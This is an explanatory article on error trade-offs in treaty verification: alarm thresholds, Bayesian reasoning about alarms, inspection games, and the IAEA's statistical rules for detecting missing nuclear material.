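# False alarms, alarm thresholds and mistaken accusations in treaty verification

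## Alarms, accusations and the two kinds of error

Treaty verification means checking whether states are keeping an agreement, most often one that limits weapons. The inspector may be another state, using its own satellites and seismometers, or an international body that sends people to look. Both must use indirect evidence, such as a seismic trace, a photograph or an inventory with a small discrepancy, to judge whether the inspected state has complied.

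Those who verify a treaty can make two kinds of error. They can miss a violation, meaning an act that the treaty forbids, or they can suspect, and sometimes publicly accuse, a state that has complied. With a given set of instruments, guarding against one error makes the other more likely, and much of the theory of verification concerns this trade-off.

### From signal to response

Several steps lie between an instrument reading and an accusation against a government. A sensor or an inspector records a signal. If the signal crosses a preset threshold, it becomes an alarm, which warrants only a closer look. In the inquiry that follows, analysts compare other sources or diplomats ask the inspected state for an explanation. If doubts remain, a government or an inspectorate may accuse the state, privately or publicly, of breaking the treaty. Somebody then has to decide how to respond.

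Different people control these steps. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served the US Congress, observed in its 1988 study of seismic monitoring that the people who can assess a monitoring system's capabilities are generally not those responsible for the overall risk. In the United States, for example, the Secretary of State signs a formal assessment of verification when a president submits a treaty to the Senate, while the intelligence agencies write their own assessment of monitoring, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Politics influences even the technical work. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that a classified presidential directive sets the formal goals for US monitoring of nuclear explosions, taking into account the risks of detected and undetected tests as well as the available technology.

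Leaders who receive the evidence last usually cannot interpret it themselves. *The politics of verification*, a chapter in a book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the example of the aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba that President Kennedy saw in October 1962. His adviser McGeorge Bundy recalled that the experts' conviction persuaded Kennedy, and that without a habit of trusting them he might well have doubted their account.

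SIPRI recommends that governments consider charges only after a standing commission of experts has worked through any ambiguity. After a charge, the matter passes to diplomats, or possibly to soldiers. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, sorted the consequences of a detected violation into four types: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. He argued that the risk of detection alone does not deter anyone who expects to come out ahead afterwards. Nearly four decades later, Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still treated what happens after detection as the fundamental question of compliance.

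### Two errors and one threshold

The Office of Technology Assessment compares treaty verification to enforcing a speed limit. Police who enforce a limit of 55 miles an hour do not ticket a driver whose speed shows on the radar as 58.7. Because speedometers and radar are both imprecise, they wait for a reading over 65. A treaty inspector also needs a margin, and its width determines which mistakes the inspector will tend to make.

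| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Violation** | Detected violation (probability 1 − β) | Missed violation (probability β) |
| **No violation** | False alarm (probability α) | Correct silence (probability 1 − α) |

The false alarm probability, α, is the chance of an alarm when the state has complied. The detection probability, 1 − β, is the chance of an alarm when the state has violated, so β is the chance of a miss. Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a miss an error of the second kind; *Interfacing biology, category theory and mathematical statistics* (2020) defines both this way for any signal buried in noise. Each row of the table adds up to one, but the columns do not.

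To see the exchange in numbers, take a treaty that caps the size of underground nuclear tests. Bradford and Sokkappa, in *A Computer Model for Analyzing Low-Yield Threshold Test Ban Treaties*, worked out the arithmetic at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory. Seismic estimates of an explosion's yield scatter around the true value, and the authors assume that the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve. They describe the scatter by a factor F. If F is 2, then 95% of estimates fall between half the true yield and twice the true yield. The monitoring state picks a "decision line", DL, and reacts to any estimate above it. With T for the treaty limit, SV for the smallest violation worth catching and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, a single test gives

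α = 1 − Φ( ln(DL/T) / (ln F / 1.96) )

β = Φ( ln(DL/SV) / (ln F / 1.96) )

In their model, crossing the line leads directly to an accusation, but the same formulas apply to an alarm. Suppose the limit is 10 kilotons, the violation worth catching is 20 kilotons, and F is 2.

| Alarm threshold (estimated yield, kilotons) | False alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 97.5% |
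| 12 | 30% | 93% |
| 14 | 17% | 84% |
| 16 | 9% | 74% |
| 18 | 5% | 62% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 50% |

An inspector who sets the alarm threshold at the legal limit will wrongly suspect half of all legal tests conducted at that limit. Raising the threshold to 18 kilotons nearly eliminates these false alarms, but the inspector will then miss more than a third of the violations.

Plotting the right-hand column against the middle one produces the identification curve, which engineers call the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) brought it from seismology into the general theory of arms control. The curve runs from the corner where the inspector never reacts (no false alarms, no detections) to the corner where the inspector always does (100% of both). A worthless test follows the diagonal between them, because its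 alarms are as frequent under compliance as under violation. A perfect test would go straight up the left side and then along the top. Real curves lie between these two, and if one curve is wholly above and to the left of another, it belongs to the better system. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio of evidence that just reaches the threshold, which is how many times as probable such evidence is if there was a violation than if there was none.

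Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better instruments can reduce both. If F falls from 2 to 1.3 in the example above, an alarm threshold of 14 kilotons gives a false alarm probability of 0.6% and a miss probability of 0.4%. No threshold could make both probabilities this low when F is 2.

O'Neill drew the curve partly to criticize the practice of rating monitoring only by its probability of detecting a violation. In 1979 the US Defense Secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale that American intelligence used to rate its monitoring this way. O'Neill pointed out that anyone can get a perfect score on such a scale by declaring a violation however weak the evidence. A treaty would not last long under such constant accusations. A detection probability therefore means little without the false alarm probability.

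He also noticed that two systems of similar overall quality can suit different users. Some are "sluggish" and seldom react, but when they do the evidence is very good. Others are "hair-trigger". An inquiry after each alarm pushes a system towards the sluggish end. O'Neill's example is a seismic network backed by a right to drill for radioactivity wherever the seismic signals look like a nuclear explosion. Drilling would bring false accusations close to zero, although the network might still miss some tests.

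### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a system has a detection probability of 0.95 and a false alarm probability of 0.05, and it raises an alarm. It is tempting to conclude that the state is 95% likely to have cheated. That is wrong, sometimes wildly so, because 0.95 is the chance of an alarm if there was a violation, and the question is now the reverse. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(violation, given an alarm) = (1 − β) × prior / [ (1 − β) × prior + α × (1 − prior) ]

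Most people would call an instrument excellent if it detected 95% of violations and gave a false alarm in only 5% of cases without one. Suppose the prior probability, meaning how likely a violation seemed before the alarm, is 1%. Of 10,000 such situations, 100 involve a violation and produce 95 alarms, while 9,900 involve none and produce 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so the probability that an alarm indicates a violation is 16%.

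The alarm still raised the probability sixteenfold. A second alarm from an independent source with the same error rates would raise it from 16% to 78%. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) describes chaining radar measurements this way, with each result serving as the prior for the next.

The same paper notes that the method has always been controversial because it requires assuming a prior. The objection has force in arms control, where there is no long record of comparable treaties from which to count how often states cheat. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017), which models an arms inspection to assess whether the host is cheating, has to draw on the inspecting nation's own beliefs about how the host might cheat. It then tests whether looser constraints on the probabilities can still guide a decision when data are sparse. But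 leaving the prior out of the calculation does not get rid of it. O'Neill found a number of technical studies that computed only how improbable the evidence would be under compliance, and inferred guilt when that probability was low. That inference holds only if the evidence would be reasonably probable under a violation.

The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of two countries that have agreed to stay on their own sides of a frozen river. One of them finds marks on the ice. An observer can easily mistake the chance that a person's crossing could have left such marks for the chance that somebody crossed. If the ice is thin, the water deep and the far bank worthless, a sensible observer will look harder for another explanation.

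### Many tests, many chances of error

Treaty inspectors usually judge many events, such as dozens of explosions or hundreds of buildings, year after year, so the chance of at least one error grows. If each of n independent tests has false alarm probability α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. With twenty tests at 5%, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so a state that complies perfectly will more likely than not set off an alarm. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that if a country conducts twenty nuclear tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the yield estimates carry a factor-of-2 uncertainty, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be estimated at 225 kilotons or more.

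Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% over twenty tests requires a stricter threshold that cuts the risk per test to about 0.26%. In the 10-kiloton example, this raises the alarm threshold from about 18 kilotons to about 27, and the chance of missing a single 20-kiloton violation from 38% to 80%. A cheater who needs several tests, unlike one who needs only one, risks detection repeatedly. At the 18-kiloton threshold, Bradford and Sokkappa's formula for repeated violations gives only about a 6% chance that three 20-kiloton tests would all escape detection.

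False alarms increase with the number of sites checked, just as they do with the number of tests. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Checking each one once, with a 5% probability of a false alarm, would produce about 17 to 66 false alarms if every operator complied. An agreement that also covered smaller facilities would have more candidate buildings to check.

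### When to accuse

Probability cannot settle whether to accuse. That depends also on what each mistake costs.

A false accusation harms a state that kept its promise, and withdrawing the accusation does not fully repair the damage. SIPRI compares such a state to the Americans whom Senator McCarthy and others wrongly called communists in the 1950s, who suffered heavily even after the charge was shown to be false. Frequent suspicion also erodes the confidence that verification is supposed to build. A missed violation leaves a danger in place while the government believes it is gone. The Foreign Service Journal adds that such a government is unlikely to develop other tools against the threat, and that poor detection may encourage cheating.

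O'Neill sets out the choice with four values. V1 is the value to a government of accusing a violator, V2 of accusing a complier, V3 of not accusing a violator, and V4 of not accusing a complier. Let P be the probability of a violation after the government has weighed all the evidence. Accusing is the better choice when

P × V1 + (1 − P) × V2 > P × V3 + (1 − P) × V4

Moving V3 to the left and V2 to the right gives P × (V1 − V3) > (1 − P) × (V4 − V2), and solving for P gives the rule:

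accuse when P > (V4 − V2) / [ (V4 − V2) + (V1 − V3) ]

V4 − V2 is the loss from accusing an innocent state, and V1 − V3 is the loss from staying silent about a guilty one. O'Neill assumes that undisturbed compliance is the best outcome for the inspector and a secret violation the worst, so both differences are positive and the cut-off lies between 0% and 100%. If the two losses are equal, the cut-off is 50%. If the loss from a false accusation is nine times the loss from staying silent about a violation, the government should stay silent until it is 90% sure.

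Honest governments can share all their evidence and still disagree. Suppose four governments receive the same alarm from the system with a detection probability of 0.95 and a false alarm probability of 0.05.

| Government | Prior | P after the alarm | V4 − V2 | V1 − V3 | Cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 16% | 50 | 50 | 50% | Stay silent |
| B | 20% | 83% | 50 | 50 | 50% | Accuse |
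| C | 10% | 68% | 80 | 20 | 80% | Stay silent |
| D | 10% | 68% | 30 | 70 | 30% | Accuse |

A and B agree about the stakes but differ in how much they initially trusted the other state. C and D agree that a violation is 68% likely, but C values the treaty highly and D fears what a violator could do. None of them has made a mistake in reasoning. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would move all four past their cut-offs, so such disagreements need not be permanent if more evidence is available.

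The rule also determines which point on the identification curve a government should choose. In the earlier example, with equal losses and assuming that a cheater would test at exactly 20 kilotons, a government whose prior is 50% should react to any estimate above 14 kilotons. With a prior of 10% the threshold is 21 kilotons, and with a prior of 1% it is 32. The last figure is somewhat doubtful because it depends on the far tail of the bell curve, and the Office of Technology Assessment warns that the tails are almost certainly a poor match for reality. A more fundamental problem is that the prior is not fixed, because the inspected state knows it is being observed and adjusts its conduct.

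### Noise, bias and wrong inference

Mistaken alarms come from three sources, and they need different remedies.

Noise is random error. Thermometers scattered around a city will give slightly different readings of the day's temperature, some too high and some too low, but the average of many will be close to the truth. Bias is a constant error in one direction, such as that of a thermometer whose zero is in the wrong place. Averaging does not reduce bias, because a thousand readings from that thermometer will all be wrong by the same amount. If seismic estimates in the 10-kiloton example run 20% too high, the probability of a false alarm at the 18-kiloton threshold rises from 5% to about 13% on every test. Analysts who see one high reading after another will also mistake them for independent confirmations when they are repeats of the same error. Calibration can correct bias, for instance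 by measuring an explosion whose yield is already known. The Office of Technology Assessment concedes that the line between noise and bias is not clear in practice. Much of what passes for noise turns out to be bias once someone understands its cause.

Correct data can lead to a wrong inference when nobody asks what they should be compared with. The Office of Technology Assessment uses an example from baseball. In 1971, reporters discovered that Willie Mays had hit 122 of his 646 home runs, or 19%, in the first inning, which is only one of nine. His club explained that he liked to surprise pitchers before they had warmed up. But Mays nearly always batted third, so about a quarter of his turns at bat came in the first inning, and he was hitting slightly fewer home runs there than one should expect.

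Arms inspectors face the same problem. SIPRI describes a hypothetical treaty that allows a fixed number of missile launchers, which move among a much larger number of shelters, with a random sample of shelters opened to satellites. If 100 launchers are legal and 50 of 1,000 shelters are open, a compliant state should show about five launchers, and a state hiding twenty extra ones about six. If the satellites count six, observers who expect compliance and observers who expect cheating will each be right that the count is consistent with their view. The count is almost worthless as evidence, because six launchers are only about 1.1 times as probable under cheating as under compliance.

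Distrust can even lead people to treat a lack of evidence as evidence of a threat. During the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s, Democratic presidential candidates claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, although there was no hard evidence of this. SIPRI reports that Maxwell Taylor and John Kennedy saw the lack of evidence of large-scale deployment as evidence that deployment was imminent. This violates Bayes' rule, because if an alarm makes a violation more probable, silence from the same system must make it less probable. With the error rates used above, silence lowers a prior of 1% to about 0.05%.

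## Inspection games in which the inspector can be wrong

An inspected state adjusts its conduct to the risk of being noticed, so moving the alarm threshold changes how often violations occur as well as how accurately the inspector judges them. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, point out that the inspected side chooses between compliance and violation, whereas an ordinary statistical test tries to tell apart "states of nature" that nobody chooses. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, add that a violator can also manipulate the data. Game theory suits these decisions because each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

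### From ticket inspectors to treaty inspectors

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with a 1997 complaint by Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of their own cost in fines. With hardly any inspectors, many passengers would travel without paying. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay and there would be no fines to collect. The two sides are in balance when the fine multiplied by the chance of a check equals the fare, because passengers then do equally well on average whether or not they pay. If the fine is 20 times the fare, inspectors should check one journey in 20. Some passengers will still travel free, just enough for their fines to cover the cost of the checks. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. It is called mixed because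 both sides leave their choice partly to chance.

Avenhaus then applies the method to a treaty with one inspector and one inspected state, and gives each outcome a value for both.

| Outcome | Inspector | Inspected state |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Compliance, false alarm | −e | −f |
| Violation, detected | −a | −b |
| Violation, missed | −c | d |

All the letters stand for positive numbers, with e < a < c and f < b. The inspector prefers compliance to catching a violator, and much prefers catching a violator to missing one. The state gains d if a violation goes undetected and loses b if the inspector detects it. A false alarm harms both sides, for example through extra visits and interrupted work.

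Suppose first that false alarms never happen. A state that violates under inspection can expect −b(1 − β) + dβ, and it will comply if this is less than zero, which means

β < b / (b + d)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, β can be as high as 90%. The inspector then needs to catch only slightly more than one violation in ten.

This result no longer holds when false alarms are possible. If the state always complies, each inspection lowers the inspector's expected payoff by eα and brings no benefit, so the inspector does better not to inspect. But if the inspector doesn't inspect, the state does better to violate, which gives the inspector a reason to inspect again. Steady compliance is therefore not an equilibrium of this simple game when α is above zero, however good the test is.

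What remains is a mixed equilibrium. Let v be the probability that the state violates and p the probability that the inspector inspects. The inspector is indifferent between inspecting and staying at home when the expected benefit of catching a violation equals the expected cost of a false alarm:

v × (c − a) × (1 − β) = (1 − v) × e × α

which gives

v = eα / [ eα + (c − a)(1 − β) ]

The state is indifferent when compliance, worth −pfα, is as good as a violation, worth d − p(b + d)(1 − β). Solving for p gives

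p = d / [ (b + d)(1 − β) − fα ]

This works only if p comes out below 1. Otherwise the state will violate even under constant inspection.

In this example, the test has a detection probability of 0.95 and a false alarm probability of 0.05, and the payoffs are a = 5, c = 10 and e = 1 for the inspector and b = 9, d = 1 and f = 1 for the state. The state then violates about 1% of the time and the inspector inspects about 11% of the time. Each side's conduct depends on the other's payoffs, so doubling the penalty b to 18 lets the inspector cut inspections to under 6% but doesn't change how often the state violates.

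Substituting the formula for v into Bayes' rule cancels α and β, so the probability that an alarm is real is e / (e + c − a). In the example this is one in six, and a test ten times as good would not change it. A better test makes an alarm more credible at any given rate of violation, but it also makes violations rarer, and the two effects offset each other exactly.

### Announcing the threshold in advance

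The inspector can escape this unsatisfactory equilibrium by committing first, which is called inspector leadership. Economists know the idea from Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 work on pricing, and Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, credit the mathematician Michael Maschler with applying it to inspections in the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), a study of inspections over many periods, describes this power to commit as raising the inspector's payoff.

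In Avenhaus's version the inspector always inspects, chooses the false alarm probability α, and announces it in a way that the state believes. The state then compares −fα, the value of complying, with −b(1 − β) + dβ, the value of violating. It complies when

β ≤ (b − fα) / (b + d)

The inspector should lower the alarm threshold, and β with it, just far enough for the condition to hold. If the threshold is any higher, the state violates and the inspector loses at least a. Lowering it further causes more false alarms without increasing compliance. Exactly at the limit, the state is indifferent between complying and violating, and its compliance is an assumption of the model, so a cautious inspector would set the threshold slightly lower.

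Suppose a test's readings follow a bell curve and a violation raises the average reading by one standard deviation, which is a weak signal. If z is the threshold in standard deviations, then α = 1 − Φ(z) and β = Φ(z − 1). The table gives the smallest α that brings about compliance under a heavy and a light penalty, both for this signal and for one twice as strong.

| Penalty b | Gain d | Cost of a false alarm f | Signal (standard deviations) | False alarm probability needed | Detection probability |
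|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 19% | 55% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.4% | 51% |

When the penalty is heavy, a poor test with a high threshold is enough to deter violations. When the penalty only equals the gain from a violation, the inspector has to catch more than half of all violations, which with the weak signal produces a false alarm in nearly one inspection in five. A state that complied through five such inspections would have a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. Inspectors therefore have to accept more false alarms when penalties are weak, unless they can get better instruments.

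A lower threshold deters violations because it leads to more of them being detected. The false alarms it also produces do not add to deterrence, because they make compliance less rewarding. This is why fα appears in the condition with a minus sign.

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a different game, in which a sender may lie to a receiver and a detector sometimes exposes the lie. It proves that detectors tuned for a high detection probability induce more honesty than detectors tuned for few false alarms. Its numerical results suggest that the receiver does best when the rates of missed lies and false alarms are equal, so the threshold that produces the most honesty may not be best for the receiver.

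The payoffs may also change while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in the development of the most advanced AI by two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving its rival less time to respond. Deterring a secret advance therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on. In Gan's illustrative example, the pause remains worth its monitoring costs to both countries until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. In Avenhaus's terms, a shorter warning time raises d or lowers b. The inspector would later have to lower a threshold that deterred violations at the start, which would make false alarms more frequent.

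### A better test can leave more doubt

O'Neill used a game to show that better verification can leave more doubt about whether a treaty has been violated. The game addressed a complaint about ambiguous evidence that American officials often made in the 1980s. Eugene Rostow, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Senate in 1981 that the Reagan administration would seek provisions that "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing". A presidential commission later asked for agreements that would produce clear enough evidence of a major violation for the government to decide how to respond. Both assumed that better verification leaves less doubt.

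In his model the inspector decides whether to accuse the state, so the errors concern accusations as well as alarms. The inspector gets 1 if the state complies and is not accused, 0 after any accusation, and −1 if the state violates and is not accused. The state gets 0 for complying, −1 for a violation that leads to an accusation, and A for one that does not. Only the state knows A, but the inspector knows that it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If h is the chance that a violation leads to an accusation, the state will violate when A(1 − h) is greater than h.

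O'Neill compared two tests, each of which returns a reading of either "guilty" or "innocent".

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "guilty" reading after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a "guilty" reading under compliance | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of a violation before any reading | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of a violation after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
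| Probability of a violation after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

The improved test is better on both counts and cuts violations by more than three quarters. Yet after a "guilty" reading, the inspector is less sure that the state has violated than with the old test. The reading is much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 instead of 1.5, but the inspector also knows that few states would dare to violate under such a good test, and this slightly outweighs the stronger evidence.

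The probability settles at 50% because, with these payoffs, that is the point at which the inspector is indifferent between accusing and staying silent. If the inspector accused after every "guilty" reading of the improved test, h would be 0.76 and no state would find a violation worthwhile. Every "guilty" reading would then be an error, the inspector would learn to ignore them, and violations would resume. In equilibrium, the inspector accuses after about 62% of "guilty" readings, and violations are just frequent enough to keep the inspector indifferent after such a reading.

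The paradox applies only to "guilty" readings, after which the improved test leaves the inspector less certain than the original does. With the improved test, the inspector faces an even chance of a violation after a "guilty" reading, which happens 18% of the time, and is otherwise 97% sure of compliance. With the original test, an "innocent" reading leaves the inspector at 50%, and about three quarters of all readings are "innocent". The improved test therefore leaves the inspector in doubt less often, but mostly in the cases that require a decision. An official who judged the two tests by how clear a "guilty" reading is would choose the original, and would get more than four times as many violations. O'Neill preferred the older standard of the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations, under which verification had to allow a timely response to militarily significant cheating.

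In a second pair of tests, the original test indicates guilt after 44% of violations and in 20% of cases of compliance, and the improved test does so after 46% and in 10%. Switching to the improved test raises the probability of a violation slightly, from 12.5% to 14.3%. The new test is a "sluggish" one, meaning that its advantage lies mainly in avoiding false alarms, and the inspector does better by using it cautiously. The chance of accusing a state that has complied falls from 23.8% to 10.3%, while the chance of accusing a violator falls from 46.7% to 46.2%. States respond to the slightly lower risk of being caught by violating more often. The inspector is still better off, because the benefit of fewer false accusations outweighs the harm from the extra violations.

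O'Neill also applied the model to a flash resembling a nuclear explosion that an American satellite recorded near southern Africa in 1979. Some commentators doubted that it was a test, because the sea there is so rough that nobody would choose the place. The model supports their reasoning over the possible reply that a state might choose an unlikely place to escape suspicion. In the model, if a violation becomes harder to carry out, it becomes less likely, and the inspector should demand stronger evidence before accusing. This holds for every identification curve and every set of payoffs that the model allows, although O'Neill intended the model to clarify such arguments, not to produce numerical predictions.

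### Inspections spread over time

Game theorists took up repeated inspections in the early 1960s, when negotiations on a nuclear test ban had stalled over the number of inspections each year. The United States demanded seven and the Soviet Union offered three. An inspector with a quota must decide whether to inspect each suspicious event, because an inspection used on one event is no longer available to deter a later violation.

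With repeated inspections, timing matters as well as the threshold. Rothenstein and Zamir study a plant manager who can save money by polluting and an authority that can make one hidden inspection during the year, before a thorough one at the end. The manager wants the pollution to go undetected for as long as possible. If the authority knew when the pollution would start, it would inspect immediately afterwards, and if the manager knew when the hidden inspection would happen, he would start polluting just after it. Both therefore choose their dates at random, and neither picks a date in the last part of the year.

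A false alarm reveals that the authority has used its one hidden inspection, so the manager starts polluting at once. By Rothenstein and Zamir's formula, a test that misses 10% of violations and never gives a false alarm leaves pollution undetected for an average of 0.407 of a year, or about 148 days. A false alarm probability of 5% adds little more than a day. Raising the miss probability from 10% to 20% instead would add about 16 days. This comparison understates the harm of false alarms because the model includes only undetected time and omits the harm of wrongful suspicion.

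Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, do put a price on it. They consider a nuclear facility that receives two unannounced inspections in the course of a year and a conclusive one at the end. If d is now the gain from a year of undetected violation, the operator complies when

b/d ≥ 1/(3 − 2β) + α × (f/d) × (3 − β)/(3 − 2β)

The second term is the extra penalty that false alarms make necessary. If the interim inspections miss half of all violations and there are no false alarms, the penalty must equal at least half a year's gain. With a false alarm probability of 5% and a loss of one fifth of d for each false alarm, the required penalty rises by only 2.5%, and the best dates for the inspections move forward by a few days. Avenhaus and Krieger conclude from this that planners may ignore false alarms, but that holds only if false alarms are rare and the loss from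 each is small. Their own numerical example sets αf/d at 0.1, ten times the value above, which raises the required penalty by 25% and moves the two inspections from the end of March and the end of June to about the end of February and the middle of May.

Inspectors who announce their rule in advance can sometimes treat a series of inspections as a single test. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, show this for the case in which the payoffs do not depend on when an alarm comes. Only the chance of at least one false alarm in the series and the chance that a violation escapes every inspection then matter, and they replace α and β in the compliance condition for a single inspection. Early detection brings no advantage in this case, so the inspector may as well collect all the evidence before raising an alarm. If early detection matters,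 the inspector should compare rules by their average time to an alarm under compliance and under violation.

### Three objections

Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge in their 2020 book that their procedure for choosing the best false alarm probability, α, has never been applied, because it requires knowing what a secret violation is worth to a government and how much the government would suffer from exposure. Nobody can look up these values, so in practice inspectors adopt a conventional α such as 1% or 5%. For some payoffs in the book's model, any sufficiently high α deters violations. For others, only a middle range does, because too many false alarms make compliance unattractive, and for others no α works.

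The problem gets worse when one agency inspects many states with different incentives. Administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, once hoped to express deterrence in technical quantities such as an overall detection probability. The American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they wanted "a technical solution of a political problem". The theory partly eases the problem because, in several of the games in the book, the inspection schedule that is best against a determined violator also deters a hesitant state from cheating. The inspector can therefore use that schedule without knowing which kind of state it faces.

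A second doubt is whether the inspector would act on alarms once it has announced a threshold. In the leadership equilibrium the state always complies, so the inspector knows that every alarm is false. Following one up uses resources and uncovers nothing. O'Neill objected that a sensible government would not act on evidence it does not believe unless something forced it to keep its word, and he left such commitments out of his model for that reason. Avenhaus and Okada reply that various international safeguards systems already work this way. The reply is convincing for alarms, because an agency with published procedures can make its staff investigate every one, whatever they expect to find. It is much less convincing for accusations, because governments decide on those case by case.

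Diplomats and officials have also complained that these models presume that states wish to cheat, even states that have freely ratified the treaty. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what it would gain by cheating. His later book with Krieger quotes a comparison with airport security, where staff have to treat any handbag as a possible hiding place without suspecting any particular passenger. This answers the complaint about motives, but a state that would have complied without any inspections is still exposed to the same false alarms as one that complies only because it fears detection.

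## How nuclear material accounting sets an alarm threshold

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert uranium and plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. Its inspections and bookkeeping rules are called safeguards, and much of the work is stocktaking. The agency has put the error rates it tolerates in writing. In the 1970s its advisers set figures for the work, including a false alarm probability of 5%.

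### The material balance

Inspectors can count sealed fuel assemblies. They cannot count plutonium at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and sends the plutonium through tanks and pipes as a solution. At such "bulk-handling" plants the operator measures what enters and leaves, stops at intervals, usually once a year, to measure what is in the building, and calculates

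MUF = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for countable items, and that any other figure for them points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. At a bulk-handling plant, the agency expects some MUF because no measurement is exact. The figure can be negative, which means the plant has apparently gained plutonium.

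The inspector therefore has to judge whether a given MUF is larger than measurement error would explain. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) treats this as a statistical test. The variance of MUF, σ², is the sum of the variances of the opening stock, the net flow and the closing stock. If nothing is missing, MUF follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. If somebody has removed an amount L, the curve has the same shape but is centred on L.

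The operator makes most of these measurements, so a state could take plutonium and falsify the books to match. Inspectors guard against this by remeasuring a random sample of items and comparing the results with the operator's declarations. A state could also take plutonium without falsifying the books, if the amount were small enough to pass for measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF, and an alarm threshold on MUF limits how much a state can take this way.

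### The goals of 1977

Safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty commit the IAEA to "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but their model text defines neither term. The agency left the definitions to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the group worked on the question for several years and in 1977 proposed values for four goals.

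| Goal | Value |
|---|---|
| Significant quantity | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium; 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium |
| Detection time | One month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium; three months if they are still in spent fuel; one year for low-enriched uranium |
| Detection probability | 90% to 95% |
| False alarm probability | 5% |

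A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The detection times roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon components. The advisers called their figures provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms. Inspectors therefore break no rule if they fall short of the goals at a particular plant.

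The 2022 glossary keeps the same significant quantities. It treats detection probability as a target that the IAEA sets when it plans inspections in a particular state.

### From σ to an alarm

The inspector is looking for losses, so the whole 5% lies on one side of the bell curve. If s is the alarm threshold, then

α = 1 − Φ(s/σ) = 0.05, which gives s = 1.645σ

A loss of L raises an alarm with probability

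1 − β = Φ((L − s)/σ)

For this to reach 95%, L must exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ. The smallest loss that the inspector will catch 95% of the time is therefore

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

A loss equal to the threshold has an even chance of going undetected. To detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium 95% of the time, the inspector needs a σ of 2.4 kg or less. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) derives the rule behind this figure in the same way.

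Large plants are far from this. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes how Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula in 1990 to Japan's Rokkasho plant, which is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller used the IAEA's standard for reprocessing, an error of 1% of throughput, and found that with one balance a year, a loss would have to reach 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, to be reliably detected. His result implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, a σ of about 75 kg and an alarm threshold of 123 kg.

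| Plutonium lost in a year | Significant quantities | Probability of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 28% |
| 123 kg | 15 | 50% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 69% |
| 246 kg | 31 | 95% |

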